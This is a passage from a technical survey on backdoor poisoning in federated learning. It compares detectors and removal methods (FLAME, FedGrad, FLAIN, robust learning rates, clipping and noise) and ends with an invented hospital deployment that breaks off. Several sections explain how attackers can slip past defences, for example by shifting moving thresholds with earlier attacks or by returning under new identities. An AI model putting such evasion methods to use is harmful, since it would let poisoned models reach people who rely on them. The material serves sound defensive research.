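*FedSurrogate* compares eight defences, including its own, against three backdoor attacks. Twenty clients trained for 100 rounds, all taking part in every round. Four were malicious, and each poisoned 30% of its data. One attack used a complete trigger, DBA split the trigger among clients, and Neurotoxin produces backdoors that later honest updates are slow to erase. Each attack stayed the same throughout a run. The table shows the share of malicious updates caught, followed by the attack success rate (ASR), for five of the defences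 on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Complete trigger | DBA | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 99.8% | – / 46.4% | – / 99.5% |
| FedGrad | 100% / 0.9% | 100% / 0.9% | 1.0% / 99.9% |
| FoolsGold | 62.0% / 70.4% | 58.0% / 5.7% | 99.3% / 1.5% |
| AlignIns | 33.5% / 87.8% | 35.0% / 1.0% | 30.5% / 93.2% |
| FLAME | 99.8% / 1.9% | 99.8% / 2.1% | 100% / 1.3% |
| *FedSurrogate* | 99.8% / 1.6% | 99.5% / 1.7% | 99.0% / 2.1% |

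FedGrad went from catching every malicious update to catching 1.0% of them, or four of the 400 that the four malicious clients sent over the run. That is equivalent to catching all four clients in one round and missing them in the other 99. FedGrad also flagged nearly every honest update, so the server built the model almost entirely from malicious ones.

No single attack was the hardest for every defence. FoolsGold did best against Neurotoxin, the attack that defeated FedGrad. On Fashion-MNIST, FLShield, which checks updates on data held by trusted participants, caught 99% of the complete-trigger updates but only 7% of those from Neurotoxin. Detection also depended on the dataset. FedGrad caught every Neurotoxin update on Fashion-MNIST, so a test on that dataset alone would not have revealed its weakness to that attack. AlignIns caught about a third of the malicious updates on CIFAR-10 and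 at least 95.8% on CIFAR-100.

The comparison is less of a test for FedSurrogate itself, because its designers had also chosen its threshold on CIFAR-10.

### The same methods under a common protocol

Published results are hard to compare because papers use different clients, data and attack schedules. Dao and colleagues built their benchmark, which includes 14 attacks and 17 defences, to remove these differences. In the main tests, the attacker controls 10% of clients and does not know how the server combines updates. The server draws clients at random, and the attack runs for 300 rounds after the model has converged.

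Some attacks did worse than their original papers reported. DBA reached an ASR of 37.8% on CIFAR-10 with no defence, compared with 58.2% for a complete trigger with the same number of pixels. On the handwriting dataset FEMNIST, the figures were 0.2% and 65.2%. The original tests of DBA put all the malicious clients in the same rounds, which rarely happens when clients are selected at random. Dao and colleagues also found an error in the published code for A3FL, another backdoor attack, and correcting it made the attack much weaker.

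The defences also had trouble, and changing the attack schedule reversed their ranking. The next table gives ASRs on CIFAR-10 for two attacks that use the same kind of trigger. In the first, malicious clients attack whenever the server selects them and do not multiply their updates, while in the second they all attack in a single round and do multiply them.

| Rule | Repeated attack | One round, multiplied updates |
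|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |

Trimmed mean and norm clipping stopped the attack that multiplied its updates but did little against the slower one. Krum stopped the slower attack but did little against the multiplied updates, because they were far from the honest ones but close to each other. Testing against only one attack schedule would therefore lead someone to choose a rule that does little against the other.

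The detectors did worst of all. This table covers the repeated attack, with precision calculated only in rounds that included a malicious client.

| Detector | Malicious updates caught | Precision | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 83.0% | 12.2% |
| RFLBAT | 36.2% | 26.3% | 39.0% |
| FLDetector | 20.0% | 40.0% | 51.9% |
| DeepSight | 10.4% | 6.7% | 68.2% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6% | 10.7% | 81.6% |
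| FLAME | 11.5% | 4.1% | 84.2% |

A precision of 4.1% is lower than random guessing would achieve. Of the 100 clients, 10 are malicious, and the server draws 10 clients each round, so about 33% of rounds contain no malicious client. The other rounds contain $1/(1-0.33) \approx 1.5$ malicious clients on average, or 15% of the updates, so a detector that flagged clients at random in those rounds would have a precision of about 15%.

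DeepSight, BackdoorIndicator and FLAME all fall below that, and they are also the three detectors with a higher ASR than plain averaging (58.2%). If the published precision pools all the attack rounds, FLAME flagged about 47% of honest updates and 11.5% of malicious ones. That would have raised the malicious share of accepted updates from 15% to 23%, helping the attacker. The server's learning rate may explain part of the gap, since Dao and colleagues found that a higher rate strengthens attacks and set a common rate only for the defences that use a server learning rate.

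Multi-Krum's good result depends on information that no real server has. In each round, the researchers told it how many malicious updates to remove.

### More attackers or a different attack

Many papers on defences also test against DBA. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic review with experiments, argue that these tests change two things at once, because DBA both splits the trigger and uses several malicious clients, while the usual comparison uses one. None of the 19 attack studies they reviewed compared a split trigger with a complete trigger planted by the same number of clients.

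The comparison used 875 training runs. In most of them, the server drew 10 of 100 clients per round, and the data was split among clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Each set-up had three versions: one malicious client with the complete trigger, four malicious clients with the complete trigger, and four malicious clients with a piece of the trigger each. The versions shared the same clients, data and random draws, so any difference in results came from the attack.

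Increasing the number of malicious clients from one to four raised the attack success rate (ASR) in every repetition of the main experiment, by 7.5 to 64.6 percentage points on average. With 14 malicious clients, the largest average gain was 83.4 points. With the same opportunity to tune training for both versions, splitting the trigger among the same clients changed the ASR by −16.5 to +18.5 points. In a partial replication of DBA's original test, the split trigger kept 8.5 points more ASR after 100 honest rounds than one malicious client that attacked once. But four clients with the complete trigger kept 22.8 points more, and a single client that attacked four times came within 6.1 points of those four.

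Splitting helped when the pieces were far apart in the image, but hurt or made little difference when they were close together, as in DBA's usual layout on CIFAR-10. This finding is less certain than the effect of adding attackers, because Lian and colleagues ran each set-up only five times and added the tests with separated pieces after seeing the main results.

A threshold may perform worse against the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) only because more malicious clients took part. Varying the number of malicious clients and the type of trigger separately addresses this problem. Testers should also measure the attack success rate (ASR) of single pieces of the trigger. In models trained on pieces, the best single piece reached a median of 86% of the full trigger's ASR, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. None of 15 papers that used DBA as a standard attack had checked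 for this response to single pieces.

Split triggers did not get past filters more easily than complete ones on CIFAR-10. FLAME accepted 17% of the malicious updates with pieces of the trigger and 22% of those with the complete trigger.

FLAME rejected 78% of malicious updates in experiments by Lian and colleagues but 11.5% in those by Dao and colleagues. Both used CIFAR-10, the same network design, 10 of 100 clients per round and the same Dirichlet value. Lian and colleagues used 4 malicious clients instead of 10 and trained them three times as long as honest ones, which may have made their updates stand out. Whatever the cause, a detection rate can differ about sevenfold between tests with similar setups.

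### An attack that changes between rounds

Attacks published since 2023, such as 3DFed, A3FL and IBA, adapt to the state of training. In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, IBA ended with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% against every detector. Their table shows Multi-Krum catching 82% of IBA's updates with 82% precision, although they write that detection fell to near-random levels.

Another of their results may offer a better explanation. IBA's trigger already succeeded up to 60% of the time before any client had sent a malicious update. Such a trigger exploits weaknesses that exist even in an honestly trained model, so no threshold on updates can stop it completely. Testers should measure the attack success rate (ASR) on a model trained without malicious clients and count only the increase over that baseline as the effect of the backdoor.

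BackdoorIndicator seems to have caught 99% of IBA's updates, but its precision was 13.5%. Flagging every client in every attack round would catch 100% with a precision of about 15%. Against DBA, BackdoorIndicator kept the attack success rate (ASR) to 2.1%, with nearly the same recall and precision as against IBA. The server may have kept the backdoor out by hardly updating the model in those rounds.

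Evaluations that change the attack during a run are less common. An early one is *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation* (2021), which tests clients that attack continuously, clients that attack only after a set number of honest rounds, and clients that switch at random between honest and malicious behaviour. It also includes a targeted attack, but it treats a rise in accuracy as evidence of protection, and accuracy is a weak indicator of whether a model has a backdoor.

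*Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) considers a server that does not know the attackers' methods or number. Different groups of malicious clients may use different attacks in the same round and switch attacks between rounds. Every existing defence the researchers examined failed against at least one attack. Their server chooses among several defences during training, which improved both the average and the worst result. They then designed a new attack that did 5% to 15% more damage than earlier ones, so choosing among defences did not make the server safe against an unfamiliar method. Most of the attacks they describe aim to lower accuracy.

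One of the defences they describe, Balance, has a threshold that moves without reacting to the clients at all. The server computes a reference update $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ from its own data and accepts client $k$ in round $t$ of $T$ if

$$\|\Delta_{\text{ref}} - \Delta_k\| \le \varphi\, e^{-\kappa t/T}\, \|\Delta_{\text{ref}}\|$$

where $\varphi$ sets the initial limit and $\kappa$ sets how quickly it shrinks. An attacker who changes methods cannot loosen this limit directly. The cost falls on honest clients. With illustrative values of $\varphi = 2$ and $\kappa = 1$, the limit falls from 2 times the reference length to 0.74 times. An honest update of the same length as the reference, but at right angles to it, is 1.41 times that length away. The server would reject it from about 35% of the way through training, and honest updates tend to scatter more as the model converges.

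*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025; not the older defence with a similar name) tests a moving threshold against attackers who alternate between honest and malicious rounds. Each client has a reputation based on its performance, its anomaly scores and its behaviour over time. The threshold becomes stricter as the model converges and when the server has recently seen attacks. Clients in the middle range keep part of their weight. The tests used three image datasets and 100 clients, 5% to 30% of them malicious, and the paper reports up to 16% more robustness than rival methods. The attacks it lists damage the model in general or flip labels, and none plants a triggered backdoor, so the results don't show whether the threshold would react to an attack that does no visible harm.

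In the meta-Stackelberg tests by Li and colleagues, the mixed attacks run simultaneously throughout training. Mixing attacks also does not necessarily make a test harder. They compared six ways of combining updates against two backdoors, each with and without a second group of clients attacking accuracy. The second group lowered the backdoor's attack success rate in eight of the twelve comparisons, left it at 100% in two and raised it by less than five percentage points in two. Their learned attackers vary what they send from round to round, but none switches to a different kind of attack. Such a switch would be worth testing, because the server adjusts its policy only early in training, and a policy that skipped the adjustment failed.

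Some tests are too short for the attack to change during training. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), an evaluation for federated intrusion detection, tests an attacker who knows the defence and tries to look ordinary on clean data. Its runs last only three or five rounds, which would barely fill the window of a threshold based on past rounds.

### Why the order of attacks matters

A defence that uses data from earlier rounds can stop two attacks separately but fail when one follows the other. In the earlier SAFELearning example, a server stored deviations before removing anything, so even an attack it caught raised its threshold. The table continues that example, with deviations at ten times the normal level for five rounds.

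| Round of the conspicuous attack | Deviation | Threshold | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 2 | 10 | 3.36 | Yes |
| 3 | 10 | 5.52 | Yes |
| 4 | 10 | 7.68 | Yes |
| 5 | 10 | 9.84 | Yes |
| Next round | | 12.00 | |

The detector makes no errors in these five rounds. In the next round, it would accept a backdoor with a deviation of 11, which it would have easily caught at the start. An evaluation that restarts training for every attack cannot reveal this failure.

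A client's own record can cause a similar problem. FedSurrogate's cut-off for clearing suspects, which is at most 0.4, applies to the plain average of each client's scores over all the rounds so far. Suppose a malicious client scores 0.1 in each of 50 honest rounds and 0.9 in each round after it starts to attack. After $k$ rounds of attack, its average is

$$\frac{50 \times 0.1 + 0.9k}{50 + k}$$

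which does not rise above 0.4 until $k = 31$. The server could clear this client for 30 rounds, at 70% of the normal weight. The period would be shorter if other suspects had low scores, which would lower the cut-off. A client that attacked from the first round would have an average of 0.9 throughout and would never be cleared, and the published tests cover only attacks that stay the same for a whole run. An average that gives more weight to recent rounds would react sooner, though it would also forget an old attack sooner.

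Testers can check for such effects using two existing attacks that the defence already stops. They can run the attacks one after the other, in both orders, and compare the attack success rate with that of each attack alone.

### Clients that come back

Palit cites returning attackers as a reason for a defence to keep a record of past rounds, but a client's record does not carry over to a new identity. If the malicious client in the earlier cumulative-sum example leaves after five appearances, one short of triggering the alarm, and returns under a new name, its total restarts at zero.

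In *Integrating Identity-Based Identification against Adaptive Adversaries in Federated Learning*, Szeląg, Chin and colleagues (2025) tested malicious clients that reconnect with a different attack. Twenty clients trained a model to predict diabetes from 70,692 survey responses, divided equally among them. The malicious clients began with a crude attack on accuracy. After the server disconnected them, they immediately reconnected and used a less conspicuous attack.

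Without an identity check, the final accuracy was 50.5% when the server used Krum and 58.1% with trimmed mean. With Krum, the model partly recovered after each return, but to a lower accuracy each time.

The remedy is a cryptographic identity check. The server issues each client a secret key derived from the client's identity. To connect, the client must answer a challenge that requires this key, and the server refuses identities it has disconnected before. With this check, final accuracy was 74.0% for Krum and 74.6% for trimmed mean.

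The experiment supports the narrow claim that keeping detected attackers out helps. The paper does not state how many of the 20 clients were malicious, and the attacks lowered accuracy without planting a backdoor. An attacker trying to plant a backdoor also has less reason to provoke a disconnection.

The check proves that a client holds the key for a certain identity, but not that the person behind the client has only one identity. In the published demonstration, the client announces its own identifier and the server issues a key for it, so a banned client could presumably register again with a new identifier. Szeląg and colleagues recognise this limit and recommend the method for settings where identities are hard to replace.

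Permanent exclusion also makes false positives more harmful, because an honest client that the server rejects by mistake loses all its remaining rounds instead of just one. If the server's mistakes are independent and its error rate per round is low, an honest client that takes part in 50 rounds is much more likely to be banned at some point than to be rejected in any given round.

| False positive rate per round | Honest clients banned, if one flag is enough | Honest clients banned, if it takes three flags |
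|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 92% | 46% |

Clients with unusual data would do worse, because the server would misjudge them repeatedly. Rejection by Krum or trimmed mean is a poor reason for banning any client, because both methods discard honest contributions even when nobody is attacking. Szeląg and colleagues do not report how many honest clients their server disconnected.

A server that cannot verify identities could give new clients little weight until they have built up a record. When training draws on millions of phones, though, almost every client in a round is new, so lowering their weights would leave a malicious client with about the same share of the total weight as before.

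### Combinations without a test

The table lists the main evaluations, with two from earlier sections for comparison: FAROS, which adapts its score to the current round, and the tests by Fenaux and colleagues against attackers with full information.

| Evaluation | Attack within a run | Attacker aware of the defence | Threshold | Malicious share | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FedSurrogate* | Fixed | No | Moving, with a cap | 20% | Four image datasets | FedGrad's detection fell from 100% to 1% against a different attack |
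| Dao and colleagues | Fixed, or adjusts its trigger | No | Depends on the defence | 10% | CIFAR-10 for the detectors | Three of six detectors did worse than plain averaging |
| Lian and colleagues | Fixed, then stops | No | Depends on the defence | 1%, 4% or 14% | Mainly three image datasets | Adding attackers mattered more than splitting the trigger |
| FAROS | Fixed | No | Moving score, fixed number kept | Not stated | CIFAR-10, EMNIST | ASR of 0.5% to 3.8% |
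| Fenaux and colleagues | Fitted to each defence | Yes, fully | Depends on the defence | Up to 40% | Mainly CIFAR-10 | Broke all seven defences tested |
| Li and colleagues | Mixed, or learned and varying | Learned attackers trained against it | Moving | 5% or 20% for backdoors | Digits, CIFAR-10 | ASR of nearly 50% when the server did not know the trigger |
| Yue and colleagues | Mixed, or switches between rounds | Knows the clients' data | Server switches between defences | Unknown to the server | Several tasks | No existing defence handled every attack |
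| Younesi and colleagues | Fixed, or alternates | Tries to look normal | Moving | 5% to 30% | Three image datasets | Up to 16% more robust, no backdoor tested |
| Szeląg and colleagues | Changes after disconnection | Notices the disconnection | Fixed rule | Not stated | Diabetes survey | Accuracy of 51% to 58%, or about 74% with identity checks |

The largest gap is that no test in the table has an attacker who knows the moving threshold and switches from one kind of backdoor to another during the run. Li and colleagues come closest. They trained attackers against the server's policy beforehand and let them vary their updates, but the attackers kept the same trigger and target throughout.

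Existing tests also omit thresholds computed from a baseline window, even though these are the ones that an earlier phase of an attack can shift. The only test of returning clients used fixed rules and measured accuracy, so it did not measure the attack success rate when a client returns under a new identity after the server's threshold has moved. Nearly all the backdoor results come from small images, so there is little evidence about text, which many real federations of phones train on.

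## Limiting the damage from updates that pass

None of the detectors described so far stops every malicious update, so the operator also has to limit how much accepted updates can change the model and repair any damage they cause.

### How far malicious clients can move the model

Suppose the server clips every update to length $C$, averages $n$ updates with equal weight and multiplies the average by a server learning rate $\eta$. If $m$ of the updates are malicious, their part of the change is $\eta/n$ times the sum of $m$ vectors, none longer than $C$. A sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together, so in one round the malicious clients move the model by at most

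$$\frac{\eta\, m\, C}{n}$$

They reach this limit only if they all send updates of length $C$ in the same direction. Over many rounds, the limits add up.

In the invented example from the first section, one client in 20 was malicious, and the average length of an honest update fell from 3.0 in round 10 to 0.35 in round 400. The table shows the farthest that client could move the model with $\eta = 1$, assuming the average honest length fell by the same percentage every round.

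| Period | Clipping at a fixed length of 5 | Clipping at the average honest length |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 10 to 400 | 98 | 24 |
| Rounds 300 to 400 | 25 | 2.3 |

The moving limit cuts the total movement to a quarter, and to less than a tenth in the last hundred rounds, when backdoors last longest. The bound is proportional to $C$, so an attacker who has inflated the limit by 80% can move the model 80% farther.

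Rejecting honest updates makes $n$ smaller, which raises the bound. Nguyen and colleagues warn that clients can lie about their dataset sizes, so the bound also assumes equal weights.

Drawing more clients per round does not reduce the average influence if the malicious share stays the same, because $m$ grows with $n$. Lowering $\eta$ reduces it but slows honest learning by the same factor.

### Why a small movement can still plant a backdoor

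The bound limits how far an update can move the model, but the attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the direction of the move. A small update can still implant the backdoor if it changes the weights that respond to the trigger.

Sun and colleagues found that a clipping limit of 3 suppressed a backdoor that a limit of 5 did not. They drew 30 clients per round, one of them malicious, so the two limits allowed that client to move the model by only 0.1 and 0.17 per round. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports a similar difference on handwriting data, with an ASR of 7% at a limit of 3 and 37% at a limit of 5. On Reddit comments, a limit of 10 left the ASR at 60% to 70%.

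A movement of 0.1 per round is not safe in general. In *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020) used the same kind of network as Sun and colleagues and the same kind of data, handwritten digits divided among 3,383 writers. About 10% of clients were malicious, and they knew the clipping limit. With a limit of 0.25, they could move the model by only about 0.025 per round on average, yet the attack success rate was 99.5%.

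Two differences probably explain this. Sun and colleagues had the attacker relabel 7s from certain writers as 1s, and honest clients could hold correctly labelled 7s from the same writers, so their updates worked against the backdoor. Ozdayi and colleagues used a plus sign as the trigger, which no honest client's data contained. Their limit was also far below the usual length of an honest update, 1.5 to 2, so it shortened both honest and malicious updates and left the malicious share of the total change at about a tenth.

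Over many rounds, the size of a malicious shift in the model depends heavily on how much of it honest training undoes. Suppose malicious clients push the model by 0.05 in the same direction every round. If honest training erases 2% of the accumulated shift each round, the shift settles at $0.05/0.02 = 2.5$. If honest training erases none of it, the shift reaches 25 after 500 rounds.

### Adding noise

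Random noise can blur a small malicious change, but it also blurs what the model has learned from honest clients. A limit of 5 had not stopped the backdoor on its own, but when Sun and colleagues added a little noise, the ASR fell with little effect on the main task. The code is worth checking before copying this setting, because the text gives 0.025 as the noise's variance, while the figure gives it as the standard deviation, which would make the standard deviation about a sixth as large.

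In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, noise lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 37% to 16% on handwriting and from 26% to 14% on CIFAR-10. Adding enough noise for a formal privacy guarantee reduced main-task accuracy far more. When clients added this noise themselves, the ASR on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%, but main-task accuracy fell to 67%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found the same trade-off in word prediction, where settings strong enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced accuracy.

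How well noise works against a backdoor depends on the trigger. In one test by Ozdayi and colleagues on clothing images, the limit on update length was 6 and the noise on each weight had a standard deviation of 0.03. The network had about 1.2 million weights, so the noise vector had a length of about 33, more than five times that of the longest update. The ASR was still 92% when the trigger was a plus sign, but it fell to 25% for a square. Accuracy was about 85% in both cases, compared with 93% without noise. An operator who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which result to expect.

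### Letting clients vote on each weight

Ozdayi and colleagues propose a robust learning rate, which depends on how many clients agree about each weight. For weight $i$, the server counts an increase as $+1$ and a decrease as $-1$, adds up the clients' votes and applies

$$\eta_i = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } \left|\sum_k \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_{k,i})\right| \ge \theta \\ -\eta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

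With ten clients and $\theta = 4$, the server changes the weight by the average as usual if the vote is at least seven to three. If the vote is six to four, the server moves the weight in the opposite direction from the average. A very long update gets only one vote per weight, but it can still dominate the average, so the server also needs clipping.

The reversal reduces malicious clients' influence on weights that honest clients don't consistently push in one direction. Suppose 30 honest clients each vote at random to increase or decrease a weight, three malicious clients all vote to increase it, and all the changes are the same size. Under plain averaging, the weight increases 71% of the time. With $\theta = 7$, it increases 54% of the time, which is little better than chance.

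The operator must set $\theta$ above the number of malicious clients in a round. Otherwise, the malicious clients could pass the vote by themselves when honest clients are evenly split. $\theta$ must also be low enough for honest clients to pass the vote when every malicious client opposes them. Ozdayi and colleagues chose values within this range by trial.

| Test | ASR, plain averaging | ASR, robust learning rate | Accuracy, plain averaging | Accuracy, robust learning rate |
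|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images, IID | 100% | 0% | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| Handwritten digits, non-IID | 99.5% | 0% | 98.5% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 88.6% | 9.0% | 79.4% | 77.5% |
| Clothing images, 40% malicious | 99.8% | 0% | 92.7% | 82.5% |

The defense harms the model more when data is non-IID, because honest clients disagree about more weights and the server reverses changes that some of them need. More malicious clients also increase the harm, because they require a higher $\theta$. In the last row, $\theta$ was 20 with 40 clients, so the server reversed the change to every weight on which fewer than 30 agreed.

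The protection is less reliable than the table suggests. *FLAIN* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2025) tested the robust learning rate on CIFAR-10 with 40% of clients malicious and found an ASR between 64% and 97%. A different choice of $\theta$ may account for part of the difference from the table's results. Ozdayi and colleagues also tested few ways for an attacker to adapt. They had malicious clients reverse their own training objective, and this attack failed. They did not test an attacker who targets weights on which honest clients already tend to vote the attacker's way.

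| Measure | Effect | Accuracy cost in these tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Limits the length of every update | Almost none at 3 on digits, 1.8 points at 0.25 | Allows any direction |
| Reduced weight | Shrinks flagged updates | Depends on how many honest updates the detector flags | Does nothing to unflagged updates |
| Noise | Disturbs every weight | About 8 points at the strong setting above | Some triggers survive it |
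| Robust learning rate | Reverses weights without enough votes | 0.5 to 10 points | Penalises honest disagreement |

### When to clip a flagged update instead of rejecting it

If the server flags an update only for its length, clipping it is usually better than rejecting it. An attacker who knows the limit will stay under it, so rejecting longer updates removes only honest ones.

Clipping does much less when the server flags an update for its direction or for the behaviour of the client's model, because a shorter update still points towards the backdoor. The choice then depends on how likely the flag is to be right. Let $q$ be the detector's precision, $H$ the harm from accepting a malicious update at its clipped length and $G$ the benefit of an honest one. Rejecting is better than accepting if

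$$qH > (1-q)\,G$$

In the earlier example with a malicious client in every round, precision was 50%, so rejection was worthwhile if $H$ was greater than $G$. When the attacker appeared in one round in ten, precision was about 9%, and $H$ had to be more than ten times $G$.

Giving flagged updates a weight between zero and one makes sense when harm falls faster than weight. In the handwriting test, lowering the limit from 5 to 3 shortened the longest updates by 40% but cut the ASR by about four fifths. If flagged updates behave similarly, the server can multiply them by a small factor such as 0.1 to remove most of the harm from malicious clients while keeping part of honest clients' contributions. The server should divide by the original number of clients, because dividing by the sum of the reduced weights would give unflagged malicious updates more influence.

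Rejecting the update is better if several independent signs point to the same client, or if a clipped update still planted a backdoor in the operator's own tests.

### Removing a backdoor after aggregation

A removal defence changes the combined model, so it can work even if the server never found the source of the backdoor. The simplest removal defence is fine-tuning, training the model a little more on clean data.

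Fine-tuning can remove a backdoor because the backdoor contradicts the rest of the data. In *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026), continued training by the remaining clients made a model forget backdoor data quickly, while its accuracy on ordinary data from a departed client fell only slightly. But that backdoor was not designed to survive further training, and an attacker who embeds one more deeply can make it last.

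Federated unlearning is meant to erase the influence of particular clients or data without retraining the whole model. *FedCARE* (2026) reports that, in tests on non-IID data, its method cut the ASR to 0% with an accuracy of 79.4%, while two other unlearning methods left the ASR above 25%. Unlearning a client's contribution is useful only after the server has identified the client. Pruning, which removes neurons or channels, doesn't always require the server to identify the client, but heavy pruning can reduce accuracy, according to the survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026).

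The robust learning rate can also remove a backdoor that is already in the model. Ozdayi and colleagues trained on clothing images without it until round 41, when accuracy passed 93% and the ASR was 100%. They then switched it on, and by round 124 the ASR was 0% and accuracy was still 93.1%.

On non-IID digits, the same approach with $\theta = 7$ cut the ASR from 99% to 2%, but the ASR had climbed back to 45% by round 500. Malicious clients were still taking part, so the server had to keep removing what they added. A server that checked the model only soon after the switch would have missed the backdoor's return. Raising $\theta$ to 8 kept the final ASR at 1.4%, with an accuracy of 93.4%.

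### FLAIN: a threshold set by accuracy

In FLAIN, the removal method by Ding and colleagues, the server raises the threshold until the model has lost as much accuracy as the operator will accept, whether or not anything looks suspicious.

The method relies on neurons that stay nearly inactive on clean images and become active when the trigger is present. After training ends, the server does the following:

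1. It runs a small set of clean images through the model and measures the average signal from each neuron that feeds into the first fully connected layer, where every neuron receives signals from all of those before it.
2. It sets a threshold just above the lowest average.
3. For each neuron at or below the threshold, it reverses everything that training did to the weights on that neuron's signal. If a weight started at 0.10 and ended at 0.40, it becomes −0.20.
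4. It measures accuracy on the clean images. If the loss is still below the tolerance, it raises the threshold by 0.0001 and repeats the reversal.
5. When the loss reaches the tolerance, it rescales the layer to its original length and stops.

The reversal has little effect on clean images because the signals involved are close to zero. When the trigger makes one of these signals large, the reversed weight pushes the model away from the attacker's chosen output. Pruning would stop the neuron from helping the backdoor by setting the weight to zero, but it wouldn't push the model away from that output.

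Ding and colleagues allowed a loss of at most 3.5 percentage points. They used 60 clean images per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 per class for three simpler datasets. The table gives the ASR, then accuracy, on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, four of them malicious. The malicious clients tried to make the model classify images from class 0 as the class shown.

| Data and target class | Plain averaging | Pruning | FLAIN |
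|---|---|---|---|
| IID, class 5 | 97.3% / 85.6% | 84.1% / 85.0% | 0.1% / 85.1% |
| IID, class 6 | 97.4% / 84.3% | 14.5% / 82.9% | 0.0% / 83.2% |
| IID, class 7 | 97.1% / 85.4% | 65.3% / 81.2% | 0.3% / 82.8% |
| Non-IID, class 6 (split trigger) | 94.3% / 79.4% | 88.6% / 72.4% | 1.8% / 74.6% |

FLAIN does not compare clients, so it does not require most of them to be honest. It kept the attack success rate near zero even when half of the clients were malicious.

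In the last row, accuracy fell by 4.8 points, more than the 3.5 allowed. One reason may be that the clean set is small. With 200 images, each accounts for half a point of accuracy, so seven changed predictions are enough to stop the threshold from rising. Another reason is that the published algorithm returns the first model whose accuracy loss reaches the tolerance instead of the one before it. An implementer can avoid this overshoot by keeping the previous model.

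Since the server keeps raising the threshold until accuracy falls, a model that nobody attacked loses as much accuracy as a backdoored one, and the final threshold can't be used to tell whether there was an attack. An attacker could try to place the backdoor in neurons that clean images need. The server could then reach its tolerance for lost accuracy before it had reversed those neurons. The published tests do not cover such an attack.

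### Combining detection with removal

Fenaux and colleagues argue in *Hammer and Anvil* that detection and removal fail against opposite kinds of attack. They describe an attack by its deviation $\delta$, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one.

Detectors and robust averaging, the "anvil", work best against large deviations. Removal, the "hammer", works best against small ones, because clean training can erase a slight change without rebuilding the model. Suppose detection stops every attack with a deviation above $\delta_1$, and removal erases every backdoor with a deviation below $\delta_2$. An attacker can then succeed only if

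$$\delta_2 \le \delta \le \delta_1$$

For example, if detection works above 1.0 and removal works below 0.6, the attacker needs a deviation between 0.6 and 1.0. If a stricter detector lowers the detection threshold $\delta_1$ to 0.5, no deviation gets past both. Combining two detectors would still let small deviations through, and combining two removal methods would still let large ones through.

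For the removal half of the defense, Fenaux and colleagues adapted an existing fine-tuning method that uses high learning rates. Those rates often made the weights of federated models grow uncontrollably, so they limited the size of each training step. This produced clipped super-fine-tuning, the method that a single malicious client broke in the earlier tests. It did much better against the same full-information attacker when combined with some detectors, again on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients.

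| First defence | Malicious clients needed, alone | Malicious clients needed, with fine-tuning | ASR, with fine-tuning | Accuracy, with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |
| Repeated median of means | 2 | 2 | 94.3% | 81.2% |

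Three of the six combinations kept the ASR below 50% against eight malicious clients, the most that the researchers tried. They counted this as a successful defence, which is a generous standard. With Multi-Metrics and fine-tuning, the attack still worked on more than a third of triggered images. Older attacks that did not adapt to the defence mostly reached an ASR of 3% to 4%, though model replacement reached 22% against the combination with Krum.

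The three successful combinations were also 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than an undefended model, which had an accuracy of 84.6% under attack by eight malicious clients. On non-IID data, their accuracy was 70% to 74%, with ASRs of 13% to 38%. On handwritten digits, accuracy stayed near 98%, with ASRs of 12% to 37%.

Fine-tuning in the main test used 2,000 clean images, which is 4% of the training data and slightly fewer than one client held. Using more images helped little. The operator cannot measure the ASR to decide when to stop, but could instead stop where accuracy is highest. The ASR was below 50% at that point in all 12 comparisons, though this doesn't show that it was low.

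Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that the gap can be closed, meaning that some pair of defences exists with $\delta_2 \ge \delta_1$. Their experiments support this for particular attacks on two datasets of small images, but do not prove it. Distance alone may also be too simple a description, because two malicious updates can be equally far from the honest average and differ in how easy they are to detect or how well they survive fine-tuning.

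In testing the combinations, they reasoned that the best attack on the detector is also the best attack on the combination, because it has the largest deviation that can pass. But if direction matters too, an attacker might do better with a smaller deviation that clean training corrects slowly. A harder test would let the attacker simulate the fine-tuning and choose updates that survive it. Also, $\delta$ is defined for a single round, but a server that fine-tunes only at the end has to erase what malicious clients added over the whole run.

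### A running procedure for an invented deployment

Suppose 60 hospitals train a model to classify X-rays over 400 rounds, with 20 hospitals in each round. The operator wants to withstand up to six malicious hospitals, which would be a minority even if the server drew all six in the same round. The server can read individual updates and has 3,000 clean images, of which it keeps 1,000 for testing. Twelve hospitals form a trusted group, chosen to include some with unusual patients. The numbers below are starting points to test, since experiments have not established them.

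Before the real run, the operator simulates the federation and plants several known backdoors, using updates that go right up to the limits. This shows how far malicious clients can move the model before the backdoor survives fine-tuning. A run without attackers provides the cut-off that flags 2% of honest updates. The real run then starts with these settings:

- **Weights:** every hospital has the same weight, and the server learning rate is 1.
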